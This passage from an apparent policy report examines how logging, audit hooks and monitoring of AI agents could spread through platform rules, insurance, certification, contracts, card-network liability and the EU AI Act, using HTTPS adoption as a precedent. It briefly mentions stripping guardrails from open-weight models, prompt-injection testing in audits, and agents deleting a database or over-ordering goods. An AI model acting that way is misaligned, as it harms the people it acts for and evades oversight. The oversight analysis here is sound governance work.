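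Surveillance is a related concern, because a company that holds logs for safety may also use them for other purposes. Google's addendum limits its review to "safe and compliant use", but the definition includes violations of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Google could therefore search the logs for breaches of a commercial restriction unrelated to safety. Other terms prevent it from training models on the data.

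Heim and co-authors' proposal could reduce the first problem if a public authority set the rules and companies could appeal against them. It could make surveillance worse, because governments would have a reason to ask for the logs. The safest role to require of providers is probably narrow record-keeping, in which they store account details, model versions and token counts but release the text only under a court order. These records would help investigators after an incident but do little to stop one in progress.

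### Models that bypass the cloud platforms

None of these powers applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained weights are public) and runs it on their own computer. The prompts don't pass through a cloud platform, and the user can delete any guardrail that came with the software. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models have made control through compute providers partly obsolete, and Gomes's warning that restricting access to such models without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

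Stricter rules can reduce the number of attackers that platforms catch. Suppose 40 out of every 100 attackers use open models on their own machines, and monitoring on cloud platforms catches 90% of the other 60, or 54 attackers. If a stricter rule raised detection to 95% but drove another 10 attackers to open models, the platforms would catch only 47 or 48.

The calculation treats all attackers as equally dangerous, which favours the critics. If the best open models are weaker than the best private ones, an attacker who switches loses some capability, and the rule may still prevent harm. Large open models also need expensive hardware, which many users rent. The cloud provider often can't see what its customers ask the model, but it can identify them and measure how much computing they use, so Egan and Heim's original scheme would still apply to them.

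For small models running on a laptop, the remaining opportunities for control are in the services they connect to. If an agent on someone's own computer requests a credit report, the credit bureau can still require a signature before answering, whichever model sent the request.

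## How web encryption became standard

Web browsers check each site for proof of identity, and over the past decade they have made it steadily more awkward for a site to operate without it. The credit bureau might treat agents the same way.

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a site, stops others on the network from reading or changing it, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but most of the web went without it for the next twenty years.

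### Few certificates outside the shops

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter put the number of certificates at under 300,000, against 40 million names registered under .com. Fewer than 1% of those names could have had one. Visa and Mastercard already required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants complied, but there were too few of them for adoption to spread to other sites. Other site owners had little reason to adopt HTTPS because browsers tried the unencrypted address first and left users to notice whether a connection was secure, which most could not do reliably.

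Website owners usually had to pay for certificates, and they had to install and renew them by hand. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year in 2015 for a certificate covering one domain name. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse before renewing them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, and owners still had to do the manual work.

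In August 2014, Google began to reward HTTPS sites with slightly higher search rankings. Sixteen months later, when Let's Encrypt launched, only 39% of page loads were encrypted (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*).

### Free, automatic certificates

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It issues free certificates through an automated process. A program on the web server creates a pair of keys and requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt responds with a challenge, such as placing a token at a particular address on the site and signing a random number. If the token is there and the signature is valid, Let's Encrypt takes this as evidence that the program controls the site and issues the certificate. The program can later renew it automatically. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate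 renewal.

This made certificates cheap to provide. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* quotes annual budgets of $2.61 million in 2017, when the service covered 46 million websites, and $3.35 million in 2020, when it covered 192 million. The annual cost per site fell from about 6 cents to under 2 cents.

*Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale et al., 2016) found that in the service's first months, only about half of the active sites that had obtained a certificate were using it correctly. Hosting companies closed much of this gap by turning on HTTPS for all their customers. By early 2019, hosts that did so accounted for about a third of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered.

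Let's Encrypt's contribution to web encryption looks much larger when measured by sites than by traffic. In January 2019 it had issued certificates for 58% of the domain names that answered over HTTPS. But the largest sites mostly used other authorities, and Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox. If about 80% of page loads were encrypted, Let's Encrypt accounted for roughly 3 of those 80 percentage points, a small part of the rise since 2015. Some of the sites using Let's Encrypt would have encrypted anyway, since 75% of 94,000 consistently popular sites that now used it had previously had HTTPS from another authority. These figures do not measure any pressure that a free competitor put on other authorities and hosts to automate.

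Automation also reduced what a certificate proves about a site's owner. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls the domain name but doesn't ask for the company documents that more expensive certificates require. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019.

### Warnings in the browser

Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The table shows these steps alongside the share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS. The middle two figures come from Changelog's *Let's Encrypt* and the last from ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt.

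| Date | Encrypted page loads | What had changed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39% | Search ranking advantage (2014) |
| June 2017 | 58% | Free certificates; Chrome's label on password and card pages |
| Early 2020 | 81% | Chrome's label on all unencrypted pages; compulsory public logging of new certificates |
| Late 2025 | About 80% | Optional warning before unencrypted pages (2022) |

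Encryption showed no clear jump when the label reached every page. Growth slowed from about 13 percentage points a year before June 2017 to about 9 afterwards, but there were also fewer unencrypted pages left to convert. The remaining unencrypted share shrank by about 22% a year in the earlier period and 26% in the later one, so the label may have helped a little, or the earlier trend may just have continued.

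Other changes happened at the same time. Let's Encrypt credits automation first for the growth of HTTPS, and adds that browsers began to require HTTPS for more features. The Snowden disclosures had also drawn attention to surveillance. Wider use of HTTPS in turn affected browsers. Their makers could warn about unencrypted pages only once most pages were encrypted, because users would have learned to ignore a warning they saw on most of the web. In the summary of a 2017 talk, *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, Emily Schechter of Google asked why the warning had taken years to arrive.

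### Telling owners and setting a deadline

An experiment published in 2019 gives better evidence on cause because it assigned sites at random. Many sites that had adopted HTTPS ran it badly, with outdated encryption or incomplete certificate files. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues emailed the owners of some of these sites to explain the problem and how to fix it, and left other sites alone for comparison. The main round, in March 2018, involved 21,000 emails and 8,000 comparison sites.

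After 56 days, 7% to 34% of the notified sites had fixed the problem, depending on the type of problem. The emails accounted for less than 10 percentage points of that. Recipients opened about 60% of the emails sent through Google's service for site owners, so at most about one reader in six fixed a site because of the message. Changing the subject line, the argument or the language made no detectable difference.

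Site owners needed no such help to renew certificates that were about to expire. Between 85% and 90% of the comparison sites renewed within two weeks. Browsers block sites with expired certificates, and many owners had already automated renewal.

Zeng and colleagues then studied 715 sites whose certificates came from Symantec, an authority that Chrome and Firefox had announced they would stop trusting. They emailed the owners of 665 sites and left the other 50 alone. After 40 days, about 90% of all the sites had replaced their certificates, with no detectable difference between the two groups, though with only 50 comparison sites the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Most owners had ignored advice about the other problems, but most met this deadline, after which visitors would see a full-page warning. That very large difference suggests the deadline mattered but doesn't prove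 it, because the deadline was widely publicized and wasn't assigned at random.

### Certificates in public logs

A careless or hacked certificate authority can issue a false certificate for a bank's website. Attackers used certificates from one such authority, DigiNotar, to intercept people's traffic. Certificate Transparency makes false certificates easier to discover by recording certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Each log combines hashes of its entries, so its operator can't quietly change or remove one. When a browser connects to a website, the website sends proof that a log has accepted its certificate, and the browser can reject a certificate without that proof.

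When logging was largely voluntary, it was incomplete. Manousis and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which about 9% of Let's Encrypt's certificates appeared in internet scans but not in the logs, although the organisation said it logged all of them. Chrome, the most popular browser, then required proof of logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, so an authority that skipped the log would be selling certificates that Chrome rejected.

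Google also enforces standards for the logs. In April 2016, it stopped trusting a log run by the company Certly after the log's uptime fell below 99%. Chrome is testing a new kind of certificate that cannot exist without being logged. Ahmed explains in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* that the certificate is itself proof that an entry exists in a public log.

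### The last few per cent

Chrome's figures are higher than Firefox's. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome page visits rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Much of the remainder involves private addresses, such as a home router's. Many networks reuse these addresses, so no authority can confirm a single owner. For public sites alone, the encrypted share is nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, and over 99% on Android and Mac.

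Google tightened Chrome's rules for the remaining unencrypted sites in stages. In 2022 it offered a setting that makes the browser ask for permission before opening one. After a trial on a small share of users, Google turned the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection. In October it turned the setting on for everyone, except for private addresses. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week.

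Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind the most unencrypted visits and found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them, but they had never given it attention. Some site owners object to switching. Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), written by the owner of a large archive of old pages, calls HTTPS "viral" because everything a secure page includes must also be secure, as must anything that content includes. The post also expresses a fear that Google will keep inventing requirements until independent sites give up. Chrome's prompt is milder than the post suggests, since visitors can click through it and won't be asked again if they return regularly. But the post is right that one company now sets terms for sites that never agreed to them.

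Google used that power again in December 2026, when its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* gave websites until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on certificate authorities with one common type of key. El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that about a quarter of current certificates depend on such authorities, but that over 99% of those certificates will expire before the deadline. Most website owners can therefore comply when they next renew.

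### Bulk email and DNSSEC

Email followed a similar course once the largest providers acted. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail by listing the servers allowed to send it, signing each message, and publishing a policy for messages that fail the checks. Gmail applied this rule to anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. The published policy works much like the public directory of adopters that Ozment and Schechter proposed.

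Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of mail that broke the rules, then began rejecting a growing share in April. It later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This count of messages doesn't distinguish senders who complied from senders who gave up, but Google wanted both outcomes.

DNSSEC had no comparable gatekeeper for ordinary names. The companies that sell domain names compete mainly on price, and Ozment and Schechter expected them to add DNSSEC only if customers asked. Internet providers often run the software that checks signatures, but it can only supply an address or withhold it, and cannot show a mild warning in an address bar. A provider that withheld every unsigned address in 2016 would have cut its customers off from nearly all of .com, where owners had correctly signed only about 1% of names. Adoption was far higher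 among top-level domains, which had an overseer that could require it.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

For both web encryption and bulk email, compliance was cheap, software could check it, a company that was hard to avoid had a reason to require it, and that company enforced its rule gradually. AI safety mechanisms meet these four conditions unevenly.

| Condition | Logs | Audit hooks | Monitors |
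|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Yes for computing and storage, but legal risk remains | Yes, where the framework already has them | Increasingly for computing, but not for human review |
| Automatic checking | Partly: software can confirm that a record exists, but not easily that it is complete | Yes: a harmless test call shows whether the hook blocks it | Partly: planted cases measure detection, but not whether staff act on alerts |
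| Bottleneck with a motive | Partly: cloud platforms enforce their own logs, not the customer's | Weak: most platforms for building agents leave this to customers | Partly: developers run their own on their strongest models |
| Gradual enforcement | Possible, by reporting gaps before refusing service | Possible, by asking for approval before blocking | Possible, by scoring traffic before acting on it |

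Hooks look most similar to HTTPS in cost and ease of checking. A platform could have the bank's agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action each night and see whether the hook stopped it, much as a browser checks a certificate on each visit. Logs are harder to check because, unlike certificates, they contain private data such as passport numbers. The bank could publish hashes of its records, but an outsider still could not tell which events it had never recorded.

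The biggest difference is whether the company controlling the bottleneck risks losing business. A website is not the browser maker's customer and can't choose which browser its visitors use, so Google could inconvenience millions of sites without losing their business. A cloud platform that insists on logs can lose paying customers. Email providers were in the browser makers' position, since most bulk senders pay them nothing for delivery and have no other way to reach a Gmail user.

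Gradual enforcement is easier to copy. Chrome changed its default only after four years of voluntary use and a trial. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule on every platform at once and soon announced an alternative. A slower start might not have kept the rule in place, but a trial with a few customers would have revealed their objections earlier.

Companies that receive visits from other firms' agents are in a better position to insist on signatures, because the agent's developer is often not their customer. A large network that protects websites could label unsigned agents, then slow them down, and refuse them only once most legitimate agents were signed. That could spread signatures the way browsers spread certificates. It would do less to spread logs and monitors, because a website can check an agent's signature but can't see whether the company running the agent keeps logs or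 reads its alerts.

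## Insurance, certification, purchasing and payment rules

An insurer can ask whether a company logs its AI agents' work before selling it a policy, an auditor can inspect the company's settings, and a large customer can make logging a condition of the contract. Card networks instead decide who pays for fraud and leave each firm to work out whether prevention costs less than the fraud.

### What an insurance discount is worth

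Suppose the bank pays $40,000 a year to insure its onboarding agent, and monitoring the agent costs $6,000. If the insurer discounts the premium by more than 15% for monitored agents, the bank saves more than it spends on monitoring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and reliable backups. A 25% discount would save the bank $10,000 a year.

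A 15% discount on the $40,000 premium costs the insurer $6,000. If the insurer expects to pay $24,000 in claims, the discount makes sense only if monitoring cuts those claims by at least a quarter. Data on AI losses are too scarce to show whether it does, so Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices partly on tests of the customer's system.

A discount is also small next to the cost of human review. In the earlier example, reviewing false alerts cost the bank about $228,000 a year. A 25% discount would cover that only if the premium were at least $912,000.

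### AI exclusions and AI policies

Most insured AI risk still falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and since 2025 they have been replacing it in two ways. Some exclude AI from existing policies, while others sell policies that expressly cover it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogued both, including these examples:

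| Insurer or form | Effect on cover | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forms from Verisk, which US insurers can adopt | Exclude generative AI from general liability policies | January 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley | Excludes AI broadly from several kinds of liability policy | Filed late 2025 |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Backs a developer's guarantee of its model's performance | 2018 |
| Armilla | Covers AI liability, up to $25 million since January 2026 | April 2025 |
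| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Covers failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 |
| Munich Re's HSB | Covers AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |

The exclusions differ in scope. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest Verisk form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. A baker whom the bank wrongly rejected would probably not claim under any of these headings, but Berkley's exclusion could affect her claim because it also applies to professional liability policies.

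Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms insurers filed, but approval only permits an insurer to use a form. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects the rise in filings to lead to adoption soon. But *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

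Figures for the new AI policies are no better. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. Where insurers took a visible position on a threat, they claimed to cover it 53% of the time. That percentage comes largely from marketing material, and the researchers expect a study of the actual contracts to find substantially less cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if people see a gap in cover.

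An exclusion weakens the bank's reason to monitor by removing any chance of a discount. But it also leaves the bank to pay for the whole loss, which gives it more reason to prevent one, provided it notices the exclusion. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that business owners may think they are renewing the same cover when the insurer has excluded AI or capped what it will pay.

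### Testing and logging as conditions of cover

Some of the new insurers check a customer's safeguards. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before it commits to cover, and assesses whether the customer's risk management meets international standards. Armilla also turns away some business, including medical diagnostics. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires logs. Of the policies in the table, AIUC's has the clearest published link between insurance and logging.

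The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful calls, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that ran the monitor itself wouldn't have to rely on the customer's word. Harbor has so far announced $10 million in funding, but that is not evidence of how many customers it has.

Trout and colleagues recommend that all insurers ask about incident logs, tools for observing agents, and how often human reviewers overrule the agents. They also want cloud platforms and model developers to report directly to insurers on whether a deployer has switched on content filters and how often those filters block something. These reports would provide some of the missing data on how many deployers use the safety mechanisms they have. They would also let the insurer see some of the deployer's activity, which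 the deployer may not welcome.

Insurers have another reason to require logs. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through APIs, so one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model. To apply that exclusion to the baker's case, the insurer would have to know whether the model misread her passport or the bank configured the agent badly, which it often can't determine without logs.

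That could reward the bank for keeping poor records. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the bank is more likely to be paid if nobody can establish the cause. An insurer that excludes model failures should therefore make adequate logs a condition of the policy, or it may be unable to enforce the exclusion.

### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that it has improved security. One concern is that it encourages crime, presumably because criminals expect insured victims to be able to pay.

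Trout and colleagues' own report, which compares insurers' loss ratios (the share of premiums they pay out in claims), is more optimistic. The best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29%. The gap between them and the worst-performing quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers reduced claims by selecting customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice.

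This evidence is weak because the comparison sorts insurers by their results. It would show a gap even if the insurers differed only in luck, and a bad year would probably widen the gap. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by choosing careful customers, without making anyone more careful.

They cite a more relevant German survey, in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have caused part of that difference, but businesses that buy it may also have been better run or less exposed to begin with.

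Insurers had little power to insist on multi-factor authentication while they were competing hard for customers. They eventually agreed on minimum controls that included it, and Trout and colleagues believe that an earlier minimum requirement could have reduced the ransomware losses that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. New AI insurers may face the same difficulty, because an insurer that demands logs can lose business to one that doesn't.

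Even a strict insurer can influence only the firms that buy its policies. By the estimates in the report, insurance covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so the report's optimism about the industry deserves some caution.

### Three certificates compared

A certificate could spare the bank from inspecting every integrator itself. The three that vendors are most likely to offer cover different things.

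| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI | A service company's general controls, such as security | A particular AI agent in use |
| Logs | The organisation determines at which stages of a system's life to record events | General system logs, with no rules specific to agents | Logs of the agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs |
| Monitoring and testing | Requires reliability tests but sets no pass mark | General security monitoring | Requires safeguards, and the agent must pass tests each quarter |
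| Who oversees the auditors | Accreditation bodies | The American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association | AIUC |

The ISO/IEC 42001 rule on logs quoted in ISMS.online's *Are Your AI System Event Logs Truly Defensible* leaves most of the detail to the organisation. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, adds that logs need digital signatures and protection against editing, but neither is in the quoted rule.

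AIUC-1 is more specific. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of its logging requirement, it makes logs mandatory and calls for suitable retention periods and access controls, but protection against tampering is only "supplemental". Every 12 months the auditor checks the evidence, typically a screenshot of the logging code, the settings or some sample entries. A screenshot can show that the bank's integrator had logging switched on at the time, but not that the log was complete or that logging stayed on.

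The technical tests are more demanding. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC identifies gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as prompt injections and attempts to trigger unsafe tool calls. Schellman then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

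BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that a second large certification company now offers the service. Neither company's page gives the number of agents certified, so the pages show only that the certificate is available.

### Whether auditors certify the paperwork or the agent

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises several doubts about the certificate. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so a vendor can choose which systems to submit and which tools to include. A bank might therefore see a certificate for "the agent" and later learn that the audit left out the tool that opens accounts. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Documents alone can be enough to satisfy some safety controls.

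Zeltser is most concerned about AIUC's position, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That would give AIUC an incentive to test properly, but the incentive may be weaker than the founders suggest. Leung and colleagues list AIUC among the agencies that sell policies backed by other insurers, which normally bear much of the loss.

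The value of a certificate to the bank depends on how many bad products fail the audit. In the earlier lemons example, a working check was worth $40,000 to the bank and cost an honest vendor $15,000, but the bank thought that only a quarter of advertised checks worked. Suppose 90% of working checks would pass the audit:

| Share of useless checks that pass | Chance that a certified check works | What the bank would pay |
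|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27% | $10,900 |
| 50% | 37.5% | $15,000 |
| 30% | 50% | $20,000 |

The certificate makes honest vendors viable only if the audit rejects more than half of the useless checks, and it has to reject more than that to cover the audit fee. An audit based on screenshots could easily reject too few. An audit that attacks the agent every quarter is more likely to reject enough, which is the best argument for AIUC-1 over a certificate for management processes. But these attacks test the agent's defences, not whether staff read the alerts.

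Insurers can create a certificate that people rely on. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products for fire risk, and retailers, insurers and building codes came to depend on its mark. Trout and colleagues credit its standards with saving lives. They note that US home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements in wiring and appliances may have contributed.

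An agent is harder to certify than a toaster because an integrator can change the agent's model or tools the day after an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The bank could apply this idea now by requiring its integrator to report every change of model or tool and repeat the relevant tests.

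### What customers can write into contracts

Customers could also demand safety mechanisms directly. In exchange for its business, the bank could require its integrator to log every tool call, keep the records for a year, hand over any trace on request and report incidents promptly.

There is little evidence of how often customers do this. Schellman reports that large companies increasingly ask vendors about AI governance, but it gives no figures, and it sells the audits that would answer their questions. The clearest logging clauses already in force come from vendors, with Google and Anthropic requiring some of their customers to accept logging.

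Governments have published suitable wording for purchasing contracts. In *Statement 4*, on AI auditing, the Australian government asks for logs that record a system's version and who changed the system, why and on what authority. Model clauses for European public buyers, updated in 2025, require suppliers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, but buyers can choose whether to use the clauses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits part of public purchasing and require leading AI developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Buyers could adopt any of these texts, but none of them shows how many contracts contain such terms.

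One large contract can be enough to change a product. Suppose a complete logging system would cost the integrator $60,000 a year, and each small customer brings in $15,000 of profit. The integrator would break even only if at least four small customers refused to buy without the system. A single bank that brings in $100,000 of profit could justify the expense if it refused too. After building the system, the integrator could offer it to every customer at little extra cost, though each would still have to switch it on.

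The bank then has to check that it is getting what it paid for. A contract can give it the right to audit, but this has little effect if the bank never uses it. A cheaper method is to compare the log with another company's records. The credit bureau charges for every report, so if it bills for 5,100 lookups in a month and the integrator's log contains 5,000, about 100 are missing from the log. This helps the bank notice unrecorded events, but only for tools whose use somebody else counts.

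Clauses that require incident notice can discourage monitoring. If an integrator has to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, one without a monitor will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. The bank could avoid this by also requiring a monitor, and by submitting a few planted cases to check that the integrator reports them.

Purchasing power does least to promote safety mechanisms when the customer is small or the harm falls on someone else. A bakery that buys a bookkeeping agent has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The bank in the earlier example of split incentives has no commercial reason to pay for a check that mostly benefits rejected applicants.

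### How card networks spread chip readers

Chip cards show what can happen when a rule shifts fraud losses instead of requiring new equipment. Criminals could easily copy a payment card's magnetic stripe, but copying a chip was much harder. The chip protected a purchase only if the card had one and the shop's terminal could read it. In the United States, the card's issuer generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought a new terminal mostly saved the issuer money.

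In October 2015, the major card networks changed who paid for this kind of fraud:

| Card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Card issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Card issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | The shop, through its bank |
| Chip | Reads chips | Card issuer |

Each time an issuer replaced a magnetic-stripe card with a chip card, it moved some of its potential losses to shops with old terminals. Suppose a new terminal costs a shop $2,000 a year, and the shop has $5,000 a year in counterfeit purchases. The shop had no financial reason to upgrade under the old rule, when issuers bore those losses, but upgrading saves it $3,000 a year under the new rule.

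A bakery with $300 of counterfeit purchases would still keep its old terminal, at least at first. But criminals with copied cards look for shops that can't read chips. If total fraud stayed the same and concentrated on the remaining shops, the bakery's losses would pass $2,000 once about 85% of shops had upgraded. The rule therefore created a network effect that pushed late adopters to upgrade.

A chip can't protect a purchase when the customer types the card number into a website, so criminals had a reason to move online. The networks postponed the shift for petrol pumps until April 2021 because replacing the pumps was expensive.

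The rule was workable because the networks had contracts with issuers and, through the shops' banks, with shops. Each transaction also recorded how the terminal had read the card, so the networks could assign a loss without an investigation. AI deployments usually lack both features. No single body has contracts with the bank, the integrator and the model developer, and when the bank rejects a sound applicant, the record doesn't show which firm's safeguard was missing.

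### Agents that buy things

Payments are an exception, because the card networks' contracts already cover many of the firms involved when an agent buys something. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which registers and verifies agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the customer's card number. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under this protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop using the same basic technique as the draft standard for signed web requests.

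Both schemes help a shop identify an agent and confirm that it is acting for a customer. The announcements described how agents and shops could take part but gave no evidence of how many would. An identity check also does not record why the agent chose a product.

Card networks could encourage logs by changing who pays for fraud, as they did with chip cards. They already do this online, where a shop that uses 3-D Secure, an extra check of the cardholder's identity, can usually pass the cost of fraud to the card issuer.

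Suppose a baker tells an agent to buy 20 kilograms of flour and it orders 200. The shop did nothing wrong, and the card issuer can see only that an authorised agent placed the order. If the agent's operator had to pay for disputed orders unless a signed record showed that the agent had followed the baker's instruction, the operator would have a financial reason to keep such records. Switching off the log would not save it money when the agent was at fault, because it would pay the same amount with or without a record.

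## Laws that require logging, retention and audits

A law can make a firm keep records even when no insurer, customer or card network rewards it. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it calls high-risk, including those that score people's credit. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. As of December 2026, EU law requires companies to mark the pictures their image generators produce, but the Act won't require logs from a bank's credit-scoring agent for another year.

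### When an agent counts as high-risk

Suppose the bank operates in the EU and extends its onboarding agent to score loan applicants. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The list would cover the agent if the baker trades in her own name, but may not if her bakery is a limited company, because the agent would then be scoring a company rather than a person.

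A firm can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Help Net Security considers this hard to show for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. It would be even harder for a credit-scoring agent, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people.

Many of the agents behind known incidents would probably fall outside the list. A coding agent can do great damage by deleting a database, but writing software isn't a listed use. The logging duties depend mainly on the kind of decision a system makes rather than on its tools, which largely determine how much damage an agent can do.

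### Who owes what for a credit-scoring agent

Under the Act, the "provider" is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. If the bank buys its agent, the provider is usually the integrator.

| Firm | Role under the Act | Main duties for the credit-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Provider | Build in automatic logging, explain how to read the logs, keep those it controls for at least six months, and monitor the agent after sale |
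| Bank | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Model developer, or another firm whose component is part of the agent | Supplier | Agree in writing what information and technical access the integrator will get |

The official text of *Article 12*, on the European Commission's page, requires the agent to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the agent may become dangerous or has substantially changed, helping the integrator monitor it after sale, and helping the bank monitor its operation. For the baker's loan, that would probably mean recording the score, the model version, the data the agent used and any staff decision to overrule it.

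The bank also has to understand the log. *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires instructions that are complete, correct and clear to deployers, and that explain how to collect and interpret the logs. For example, if the integrator's software writes "verdict 2" next to a rejected applicant, the bank needs to know what that code means.

Storing six months of the bank's traces costs about $105 a month, a minor expense. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. They can also meet the general duty to monitor a system by following financial rules on internal governance, so a bank supervisor's expectations may matter more in practice than the Act's wording.

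If the bank has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the integrator and the authorities and suspend the agent. Suspending it requires a working stop control, which some agent platforms lack or offer only for all agents at once. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, so the baker would at least know she could ask about it.

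The integrator must monitor the agent for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the integrator to collect and analyse performance data systematically and, where relevant, to examine how the agent interacts with other AI systems. But the bank holds some of the most useful data, such as which borrowers later repaid. Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide data, so the integrator should secure access in its contract with the bank.

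The six-month rule has a similar weakness, because each firm only has to keep the logs "under their control". If a gateway vendor holds the only copy of the prompts and deletes it after 30 days, the bank and the integrator could both argue that they never controlled it. The copies that AWS keeps for safety review wouldn't help, since customers can't retrieve them.

### Duties that reach suppliers

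The Act partly addresses this through contracts between the integrator and its suppliers. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, Article 25(4) covers any third party whose model, tool, service or other component goes into a high-risk system. The integrator and the supplier must specify in writing the information, capabilities and technical access that the integrator needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

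Such an agreement could require the model developer to report every change of model version and the gateway vendor to pass on trace numbers, so more traces might arrive complete. However, the agreement only has to cover what compliance requires, and a supplier with more bargaining power can interpret that narrowly. CERRE also points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines.

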